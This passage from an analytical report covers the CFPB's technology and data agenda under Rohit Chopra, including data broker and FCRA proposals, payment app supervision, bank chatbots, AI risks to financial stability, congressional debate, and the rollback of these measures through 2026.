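The CFPB published its proposed rule in December 2024. Its argument depended on how the FCRA defines a consumer report. Information qualifies partly based on whether it is used, expected to be used or collected for a permitted purpose, such as judging eligibility for credit, insurance or a job. Brokers argued that when they sold income data to a marketer, they did not expect the marketer to use it for lending, so the Act did not apply. The CFPB answered that this reading would undermine the Act's general ban on selling consumer reports for marketing, because data sold for marketing often would not count as a consumer report.

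The CFPB proposed to look instead at how the market typically uses each kind of information. Four kinds would generally count regardless of why the buyer wanted them: credit history, credit scores, debt payments, and income or financial tier. Criminal records, which Chopra had named in 2023, were no longer on the list. They would still count if the seller should have expected someone to use them for a permitted purpose, or if someone actually used them for one. The CFPB kept the list short to give companies a clear rule.

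A less prominent provision might have mattered more for AI. It could have made a company a consumer reporting agency if anyone further down the chain used its data to judge a person's eligibility, even if the company had tried to prevent this. In the CFPB's example, a firm sells data on travel preferences for marketing and the buyer uses it to decide who gets credit. FTC staff had earlier taken the milder view that sellers were exempt if they took reasonable precautions and could not have anticipated the use. Machine learning makes unforeseen uses more likely, because almost any habit may help a lender's model predict default. The provision would have given sellers a strong reason to monitor their buyers, but also made them answerable for uses they could not foresee.

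The CFPB's position on credit headers contradicted most of the case law. Courts had generally held, and Equifax agreed, that identifiers are not consumer reports, largely because they do not bear on the matters listed in the Act, such as creditworthiness. The CFPB replied that the list includes "personal characteristics", and that a name or address is one. It also pointed out that Congress had specifically allowed credit bureaus to give identifying information to government agencies, which would have been unnecessary if the Act did not restrict such information. The second argument is stronger, since the first depends on a very broad reading of "characteristic". The credit header provision would not have covered contact details that a broker had gathered elsewhere, so a stalker might still have been able to buy an address.

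The proposal would also have required companies relying on a person's consent to get it on a separate signed form. It offered three options for regulating data from which bureaus had removed people's names. Comments were due by 3 March 2025, after Chopra had lost his job.

### Fraud checks and tenant screening

Banks use much of the same data to verify customers' identities. After the White House roundtable, the Consumer Bankers Association wrote to the CFPB to stress this need, according to CDIA, the credit bureaus' trade association. The law firm AGG warned in *CFPB Proposed FCRA Rulemaking Could Significantly Expand FCRA Coverage* that the proposed rule would restrict access to information for purposes "ranging from fraud prevention to marketing".

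The CFPB replied that consumer reporting agencies could still supply reports to prevent fraud or verify identity in connection with a permitted purpose, such as an application for credit, a bank account or a rental home. This covers a bank checking a new applicant, but is less reassuring for an investigator tracing a suspected fraudster who has not applied for anything. AI makes the trade-off harder, because banks may need more identity data to catch impersonators, who can also use the identity data that brokers sell.

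The FCRA applies more directly to tenant screening, in which companies sell landlords reports on prospective tenants. According to regreport.info, Chopra said in July 2023 that companies may be breaking the law when algorithms produce "thumbs up or thumbs down decisions, without a second look" at whether the information is true. He gave the example of matching records by name alone, which he called illegal. A screening company that does this could attach one Maria Garcia's eviction to every applicant named Maria Garcia. A more sophisticated model would not fix this error, because the data would already be wrong.

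### Payment data and Big Tech

On 28 October 2021, in his first month as director, Chopra told the Senate Banking Committee that technology companies should have to meet the same standards as local banks. He complained that Facebook and others used "mysterious black box algorithms" and "treasure troves of data" without being held to account. The trade publication ABA Banking Journal covered his remarks in *Chopra Calls for Parity Between Banks, ‘Big Tech’; Warns Against ‘Discriminatory Algorithms’* (2021). Banks had an interest in stricter regulation of these competitors.

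A week earlier, the CFPB had ordered large technology companies to hand over information about their payment services. Chopra described some of the results in his 2023 *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra at the Brookings Institution Event*. The companies collected a great deal of data about their customers and kept much of it for long periods. Their policies did not appear to set meaningful limits on how they might make money from the data later. A customer who asked a company to delete her data could lose her account.

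Chopra then warned about the companies' incentives, citing personalised pricing as one example. If a payment app's records show that one customer usually pays $60 for running shoes and another pays $110, an online shop with the same owner could offer them the same pair at $65 and $105. Chopra said Big Tech firms "can use" payment data in this way, but he gave no example of an American company doing so.

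He also feared that the United States was "lurching toward a consolidated market structure" like China's, where Alipay and WeChat Pay handle millions of transactions an hour. American law has traditionally limited banks' involvement in other kinds of business, partly to prevent conflicts of interest. Chopra argued that technology companies could now offer bank-like services without the same limits.

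Chopra's description of the American market suggests that it did not yet closely resemble China's. He named Venmo, Cash App, Apple and Google as important payment services, along with the Visa and Mastercard networks. Facebook's attempt to launch a global currency, Libra, had failed. But customers can have little choice about privacy even in a market with several large firms, if all of them insist on collecting the same data.

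### The payment app rule

Chopra's main response was a rule allowing the CFPB to supervise the largest payment apps. Under the CFPB's *Defining Larger Participants of a Market for General-Use Digital Consumer Payment Applications* (2024), it would cover companies whose apps handled at least 50 million consumer transactions a year, except banks and small businesses. The CFPB had proposed a threshold of 5 million. According to Steptoe's *CFPB finalizes federal oversight of digital payment apps*, the bureau estimated that seven companies met the higher threshold and handled 98% of the transactions covered. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes rule to supervise some Big Tech firms* noted that they probably included Apple, Google and PayPal.

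The CFPB could already take these companies to court for breaking consumer law. Supervision would let it look for problems in advance. Its examiners ask for records, question managers about compliance, test transactions and accounts, and may issue a confidential report. The rule added no new consumer protection requirements, so although it could have helped the CFPB discover how companies used payment data, it would not have stopped them from using that data to set prices. To prevent that, Chopra looked partly to a separate rule on personal financial data and partly to Congress.

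The payment app rule took effect on 9 January 2025, and two technology trade groups, TechNet and NetChoice, sued a week later. In TechNet's *Complaint* (2025), they argued that the CFPB had to show that payment apps posed a risk to consumers before it could supervise them. The CFPB had said it did not need to make such a finding.

The wording of the Dodd-Frank Act seems to support the CFPB on this point. Congress made risk a condition for supervising an individual company, but not for supervising the larger companies in a market that the bureau defines by rule. The trade groups relied on a different passage, which requires the CFPB to consider risk when it runs its supervision programme.

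The trade groups also objected that the CFPB's rule treated very different products as one market. Some apps hold customers' money and send it to other people, while some digital wallets only pass card details to a shop. The groups said these products raise different risks and fall under different laws.

Their criticism of the CFPB's cost-benefit analysis was more damaging. They said the bureau had assumed low costs because companies would have to do little beyond undergoing examinations, but high benefits because companies would improve their compliance in advance. Both assumptions could be true only if improving compliance cost little. They also complained that the CFPB had collected data from payment companies for years but cited no findings from that inquiry to justify its choice of market. This is surprising, since Chopra had described such findings at Brookings.

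### Chatbots and impersonation

In June 2023 the CFPB published *Chatbots in consumer finance*, which reported that the ten largest commercial banks all used chatbots and that an estimated 37% of the US population had dealt with a bank's chatbot in 2022. Chopra said that financial institutions were using AI "to steer people toward chatbots" in order to reduce costs, according to ACA International (2023), the debt collection industry's trade association.

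Much of the industry used simple chatbots that looked for keywords and gave preset replies. If a customer writes "I never bought this" and the program recognises only the word "dispute", it may send her to a list of common questions, and the bank may not begin the investigation she is entitled to. In one complaint, a customer whose credit card payment was due that day described being stuck in an "endless loop" with a virtual assistant and expecting a late fee.

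The CFPB quoted eight complaints, filed between June 2020 and January 2023, that illustrate how chatbots can fail. They do not establish how often chatbots fail, because the CFPB did not say how many such complaints it had received. Bank of America's chatbot alone had handled more than a billion interactions by October 2022. One of the eight complaints was about "chat agents" who may have been human.

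Some of the other evidence was also weak. The CFPB cited a survey in which 80% of people felt more frustrated after using a chatbot, but its source for the survey was a Forbes article about holiday customer service. Its figure of $8 billion in annual savings came from a 2017 forecast.

The study contained little evidence about how generative AI performed in banking. Its evidence of invented answers came from tests of general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, in versions that are now several generations old. Most of the complaints were about chatbots that did not understand a problem or customers who could not reach a person, and simple scripted programs can also cause both. The CFPB's legal point still applies to every kind of chatbot, because a bank has the same duties whatever technology it uses.

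The CFPB described a 2022 scam in which fraudsters posing as the delivery company DHL emailed people and directed them to a chatbot, which showed them a photograph of a damaged package and asked them to pay for shipping. Chopra told an Axios event in November 2023 that AI could "simulate human interaction" in a way he did not think people had seen before, and that this raised concerns about fraud.

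Unlike the DHL chatbot, which could use the same story on everyone, a generative model could adapt its story to each victim, especially if the fraudster had bought data showing where she banked and which bills she had missed. Chopra's concerns about data brokers and impersonation therefore reinforce each other, although the DHL fake was convincing without the newest technology.

### "Winner-take-all"

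At the same event, Chopra said AI's "winner-take-all dimension" made the problem more pressing, BankBeat reported. He feared that a few companies and individuals could gain "enormous control over decisions made throughout the world". He described pools of data as assets that raised a "huge question" for competition regulators. He thought existing antitrust law could deal with them, but was less sure how regulators would find out about them.

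The usual reasoning is that a company with more data can build a better product, which attracts more users, who then supply more data. This is plausible, but it does not guarantee a single winner, because rivals can buy data or improve their models in other ways. In *A Policymaker's View of Financial Stability* (2025), Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook noted that the cost of AI could increase concentration in trading, citing a trading firm that used 25,000 of the processors that run AI models. But she said that AI might also give smaller firms capabilities that only large institutions used to have.

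### Two routes to financial instability

Chopra warned the Senate Banking Committee on 30 November 2023 that if a few companies supply AI to everyone else, many firms may come to depend on the same model. According to Law360, he said that opaque AI could magnify disturbances in a market and "turn tremors into earthquakes". He compared this with high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell extremely quickly and which has sometimes been blamed for sudden crashes. He thought it likely that many firms would trade using the same model.

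Suppose a company's shares fall by 3%. If fifty funds use different models, some may sell while others see a bargain and buy. If all fifty use the same model and it responds to the fall by selling, the price drops further, which may trigger more selling. If nobody understands the model, it is hard to tell when the selling will stop.

Chopra also worried that someone might use AI to imitate people and start a panic about a bank, an exchange or "even a credit reporting agency". He stressed that this might be a deliberate attack on the financial system. He said that the FSOC should not become a "book report club" and wanted it to consider using its powers, which include subjecting important firms or activities to stricter standards.

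Two weeks later, the FSOC identified AI as a vulnerability in the financial system. It recommended that regulators and companies build their expertise and monitor the technology. This gave Chopra's warning some official support, although he was a member of the council. The recommendations were much closer to further study than to the stronger measures he had wanted the council to consider.

In a speech two years later, Cook discussed the first of these dangers, with more evidence on both sides. She said automated traders reacting to the same signal can cause excess volatility, but in some cases their similar trades have helped prices adjust without making markets less stable. In one experiment by Federal Reserve economists, AI agents were less likely than human traders to ignore their own information and copy others.

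That result is encouraging, but it does not fully address Chopra's concern, because copies of one model can make the same mistake without imitating each other. Cook also described more relevant research on whether trading algorithms would learn to collude. It suggests that trading firms have strong incentives to use different strategies, which would also make Chopra's scenario less likely. Cook noted that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange requires its members to be able to explain and reproduce their algorithms' decisions, which may limit the use of generative AI for trading there. She treated AI as a longer-term issue and judged the financial system as a whole to be resilient.

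In June 2026 Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, warned regulators that they were unprepared for an "agentic AI bank run", Banking Dive reported. Foster imagined customers giving AI agents standing orders to move their money at the first rumour that a bank was in trouble. He said that with such agents, the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank could have happened in seconds instead of hours.

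This combines the two dangers Chopra described. A false message could start the panic, and thousands of agents following similar instructions could spread it before anyone checked the facts. In Foster's scenario, this could happen even if every agent did exactly what its owner had asked.

The Federal Reserve can lend to a bank during a run, but Foster said it could not rely on financial reports that were three months old. He proposed that banks use shared open-source software to show regulators their assets in real time. He also worried that smaller banks lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos model and were getting weaker cyber defences than large ones, which could drive further consolidation in banking.

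## How supporters and critics judged the agenda, and what became of it

Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, opened a House hearing on 14 June 2023 by accusing Chopra of McCarthyism. At the same hearing, Bill Foster called the CFPB a "beacon of protection" and told Chopra that a "coming onslaught of deep-fake AI impersonation" would make his job harder. Three years later, Foster warned of an AI bank run. The hearing remarks appear in the House Committee on Financial Services' *The Semi-Annual Report of the Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection* (2023).

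Most people judged Chopra's work on technology according to their view of the CFPB itself. Democrats and consumer groups wanted a strong agency and praised him for using its powers. Republicans thought the agency had too much power and too little oversight, and at the hearings they attacked his methods far more than his warnings about AI.

### Support, and some agreement

Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, made the case for the CFPB in December 2024. Most people have no "fancy lawyers" or "high priced lobbyists", he said in the committee's *Consumer Protection* (2026), and the CFPB is "their advocate and their voice". He was speaking about finance in general, but his argument applies well to AI. Someone refused a $5,000 loan by a model cannot inspect it, and the loss is too small to justify a lawsuit. A CFPB examiner can ask the lender for the model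 and for records of thousands of other decisions.

Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House committee, applauded the CFPB's "excellent work" in November 2023 and cited 82% public support for the agency, including 77% among Republicans. Those figures measure support for the agency's existence, so they are poor evidence of what people thought about its rules on data or algorithms. After the June 2024 hearings, Public Citizen's *CFPB director reports to Congress on agency's activities and yes, its funding*, a short post on a consumer law blog, accused the agency's opponents of a "relentless and cynical effort" to undermine it. The post criticized their motives but did not answer their legal arguments.

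Chopra found his clearest Republican support on open banking, which lets customers send their account records to another company. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives customers a right to those records in electronic form. Chopra told French Hill, an Arkansas Republican, that a lender with such data might decide, "maybe I shouldn't rely on this credit score", and look at the applicant's actual income and expenses.

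Patrick McHenry, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, called Chopra's open banking proposal "far from perfect" but "a good step". He wanted Congress to write the policy into law so that it would not be subject to "the whims of any Administration" (House Committee on Financial Services, *The Semi-Annual Report of the Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection*, 2024). Chopra also asked Congress for stronger privacy law, but it passed none before he left.

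Republicans also used the privacy argument against the bureau. A CFPB employee had sent confidential records to a personal email account, and Hill said the incident could have affected 250,000 consumers and 50 financial institutions. Barry Loudermilk, a Georgia Republican, asked how the public could trust the bureau with data it was "not even willing to protect". Chopra answered that nobody had hacked the bureau's systems and that he had referred the matter to investigators, including the Inspector General. The incident embarrassed an agency that lectured others about data, but it also supports Chopra's view that large collections of personal data are dangerous whoever holds them.

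### Guidance in place of rules

Barr's most serious objection was that Chopra regulated through guidance instead of formal rules. An agency must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them before it makes a binding rule, but it can issue guidance without those steps. In June 2023, Barr said Chopra used bulletins, circulars and advisory opinions to "sow doubt and confusion", and in November he called this a "lawless regulations-without-rules approach".

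Barr's example was a policy statement on abusive practices. He asked Chopra whether a pop-up box was abusive, and then whether multiple click-throughs were. Chopra said neither was a violation "on its own". Barr concluded that nobody knew what "abusive" meant, and that companies would redesign their websites and customer service to avoid anything resembling the bureau's examples. He argued that, in practice, the examples imposed new requirements that nobody had been able to comment on.

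Chopra said he "completely" disagreed. He said the bureau had summarised past cases to show how regulators and courts applied the statute, and that "Congress wrote the words."

Chopra's answers about pop-ups were legally reasonable, because the statutory test depends on whether a design materially interferes with a customer's understanding. But Barr was right that such answers give limited help to a company planning a product. If the CFPB had instead required that customers be able to cancel a service in three clicks, companies would have known exactly what to do, but one could have offered a three-click route to a chatbot that never processes the cancellation. Regulators can stop that trick more easily with a broad standard, but it leaves honest companies less certain.

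Chopra told the same hearing that more guidance helped "small and nascent firms looking to develop new products and services". Banks had also seen some value in guidance. Sylvia Garcia, a Texas Democrat, entered into the record an October 2021 Consumer Bankers Association paper titled "The Case for Regulation Through Rulemaking & Guidance". Guidance helps most when it answers a company's specific question. The circulars on credit denials came close to doing so, but the bureau's remarks about searching for less discriminatory models gave lenders no method or threshold. Earlier fears that Chopra's warnings would deter lenders from using new data therefore apply more strongly to the remarks on model searches.

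### How far the statutes reach

Barr also said that Chopra acted outside his statutory mandate. This criticism is more persuasive for some measures than for others. The duty to explain a credit denial is in ECOA's text, but the plan to treat names and addresses from credit reports as consumer reports went against most court decisions. The open banking rule falls between the two. The statute deals only with access to data, but the CFPB's rule also made banks share information for initiating payments (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Open Banking Regulation in 2026*, 2026).

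In June 2024 William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, complained that wild swings in policy after each election hurt businesses. Chopra replied, as Consumer Finance Monitor reported, "We try to enforce the rule as you wrote it." He added that under the law, policy "shouldn't have been that different" from one administration to the next. Timmons had the stronger argument, because the statutes contain broad words such as "unfair" and "discriminate" that directors with different views can, in good faith, apply differently.

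### Politics and the last months

McHenry told Chopra at that month's House hearing that the CFPB had become "an arm of President Biden's political operation". Much of the complaint was about the administration's campaign against bank and card fees. Tim Scott of South Carolina, the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, made a charge more directly about technology.

After the November 2024 election, Scott asked financial regulators to stop making rules until Trump took office. He told the Senate hearing in December that the main banking regulators had agreed, but that Chopra was continuing with a "unilateral partisan agenda". His examples included a final rule that expanded the CFPB's own jurisdiction and a proposal "seeking to upend the fraud prevention industry". These descriptions fit the payment app rule and the data broker proposal.

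Chopra presented the same work as common ground, saying there was "growing bipartisan consensus" on the need to act against intrusive surveillance. He also said the CFPB was scrutinising AI and "reputation-based algorithms" so that nobody could use them to shut people out of banking. This appealed to Republican anger about "debanking", the closing of accounts for political or religious reasons. Scott said Chopra had "latched on to" the issue since the election.

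The timing partly supports Scott's criticism, because the bureau finished or published several measures in its last three months under Chopra. But work on them began before the election. Chopra announced the data broker plans in August 2023 and had proposed the payment app rule by that November. His term had not expired, so he was also entitled to keep working. Finishing late did make the rules easier to repeal, because Congress can use a quick procedure to overturn rules that an outgoing administration completes near its end.

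### The January 2025 interview

On 10 January 2025, Chopra looked back on his work in a podcast interview with Tammy Haddad, described in Washington AI Network's *CFPB Director Rohit Chopra Discusses AI Oversight*. He said the largest technology companies "almost run their own kind of governments" and asked who held them accountable. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg criticised the CFPB on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day.

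Chopra repeated his fear of personalised pricing, this time with the example of an airline that knows a customer must get to a funeral quickly. He also said that companies wanted ever more information, sometimes to feed "foundational AI models" on which others would build, and that there had to be "reasonable limits" on the data they could harvest and sell. His measures would have done little to limit the use of data to train AI models. The data broker proposal dealt with sales of data, and a technology company that trains a model on its own customers' payments does not have to buy that data.

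When asked what he would advise the new administration, Chopra warned against "crowning corporate royalty". He said America had done well because many small companies competed and did not need "permission slips from the very biggest companies". Scott had used similar language a month earlier, accusing the CFPB of trying to "pick winners and losers". Both men claimed to be defending newcomers, but Scott thought the main obstacle was regulators, while Chopra thought it was the dominant companies.

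Chopra said he planned to serve out his term. He also asked whether people who talked of "deleting agencies" were "tempting a big financial crisis". Trump dismissed him three weeks later.

### After the dismissal

The new administration ordered the CFPB to stop work and shut its headquarters, Axios reported. The technologists Chopra had brought in stopped studying discrimination in lending and the quality of chatbots. A former senior official told Axios that companies using AI for loans or payments could now engage in a "race to the bottom" that would disadvantage smaller, law-abiding competitors. Axios gave no example of a company that had already cut its protections.

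| Measure | Date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on credit denials by complex models | May 2022 | CFPB withdrew it in May 2025; the statutory duty to give reasons remains |
| Home valuation rule | June 2024 | Took effect in October 2025 |
| Open banking rule | October 2024 | A court has blocked enforcement; CFPB is rewriting it |
| Payment app rule | November 2024 | Congress and Trump repealed it in May 2025 |
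| Data broker proposal | December 2024 | CFPB withdrew it in May 2025 |
| Disparate impact under ECOA | In the regulation since the 1970s | CFPB removed it from July 2026; two lawsuits are pending |
| CFPB technologists | Recruited under Chopra | AI work halted in February 2025; an appeals court blocked mass layoffs in June 2026 |

The withdrawal of the guidance on credit denials is relevant to the argument between Barr and Chopra because any new duties the guidance had created would have ended with it. A lender with a black-box model still has the same basic duty as before. ECOA entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons, and CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau's page on Regulation B, still lists adverse action notices among the subjects the regulation covers. But without the bureau's opinion on difficult details, such as whether "purchasing history" is specific enough, the lender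 can now argue for a looser reading.

Data brokers gained more from the policy change. The FCRA still binds companies that plainly produce consumer reports, but other brokers can keep arguing that it does not apply to them. The large payment apps no longer face routine examinations under Chopra's rule, although the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices still covers them. Congress repealed the rule under the Congressional Review Act, so the CFPB cannot issue a substantially similar one unless Congress authorises it.

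### The reversal on disparate impact

The largest change concerns disparate impact, which Regulation B calls the "effects test". On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July, that removed the test and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the agency had never taken that position in the nearly 50 years since the Act came into force.

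Under the new regulation, lenders no longer risk having to justify keeping a model when an equally accurate one would approve more Black applicants, unless someone can prove they intended to discriminate. The change also weakens the home valuation rule's nondiscrimination requirement, because that requirement depends on what the law forbids. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court accepted such claims in 2015.

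The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants to focus on statements that show an intent to discriminate. The National Fair Housing Alliance says this would let regulators ignore digital redlining, such as when a lender markets its loans mainly to White neighbourhoods. An advertising algorithm can produce that result without anyone making a discriminatory statement.

GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, records that the CFPB under Chopra's successors expected this rule to lower compliance costs, which might lead to lower prices or faster decisions. The bureau also expected that some consumers might face weaker legal protection or "greater barriers to credit". It lacked the data to quantify the savings for lenders, so its case for the rule has a weakness similar to the one Chopra's critics had found in his cost estimates for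 payment apps.

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in May 2026 with the community group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. Both companies help lenders test their models for discrimination, which gives them expertise but also a commercial interest in the old rule. The Alliance used four language models to analyse more than 64,500 public comments on the proposal and found that 96% of the unique comments opposed removing disparate impact. This is strong evidence that the people who commented were opposed, but the court has to decide what the statute means.

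The plaintiffs may struggle on that question. In the 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court relied partly on the words "otherwise make unavailable", which it read as covering a policy's effects. ECOA has no such phrase. The old Regulation B relied on legislative history showing that Congress expected an effects test. Consumer Finance Monitor says the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority "may well rule" against disparate impact. The new rule applies in the meantime because the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction. Written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027.

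The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second lawsuit on 29 October 2026. Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, says that credit discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways in the age of AI-enhanced financial products" (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Chopra gave a similar warning at the Trustmark event five years earlier. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the FTC, the other main consumer agency, had ended its own enforcement of disparate-impact claims. Lenders are therefore unlikely to face such cases from it.

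### Open banking, the bureau's staff and the states

The open banking rule had the most support across parties, but it too has stalled. On 29 October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing it until the bureau finishes a new version (Cooley's *Court Enjoins CFPB's Open Banking Rule Pending New Rulemaking*). Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) said in April that the rule "exists on paper, but not in practice". By August the CFPB had sent a new proposal to the White House for review (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026). The Dodd-Frank Act still gives customers a right to their records, but banks and technology companies do not yet know the terms on which they must share those records.

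Chopra had put this rule, the payment app rule and the home valuation rule through the formal procedure that Barr demanded, but only the home valuation rule took effect and stayed in force. It had the advantages of a direct order from Congress and five other agencies as co-authors. The procedure gave the public a chance to comment, but it did not protect a rule from a hostile Congress or a new director.

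The CFPB's ability to enforce what remains is also in dispute. In June 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington blocked the administration's attempt to lay off nearly two-thirds of the bureau's staff (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). House Republicans have since introduced a bill that would change the bureau's funding and its powers to make rules, supervise companies and bring cases (PYMNTS, 2026, *House Bill Would Rewrite CFPB Supervision and Enforcement Rules*).

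Some states have taken up parts of the agenda. Legislators have proposed their own open banking laws. In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over its use of AI in underwriting. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models adequately for unequal effects and had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. One model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which she said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.
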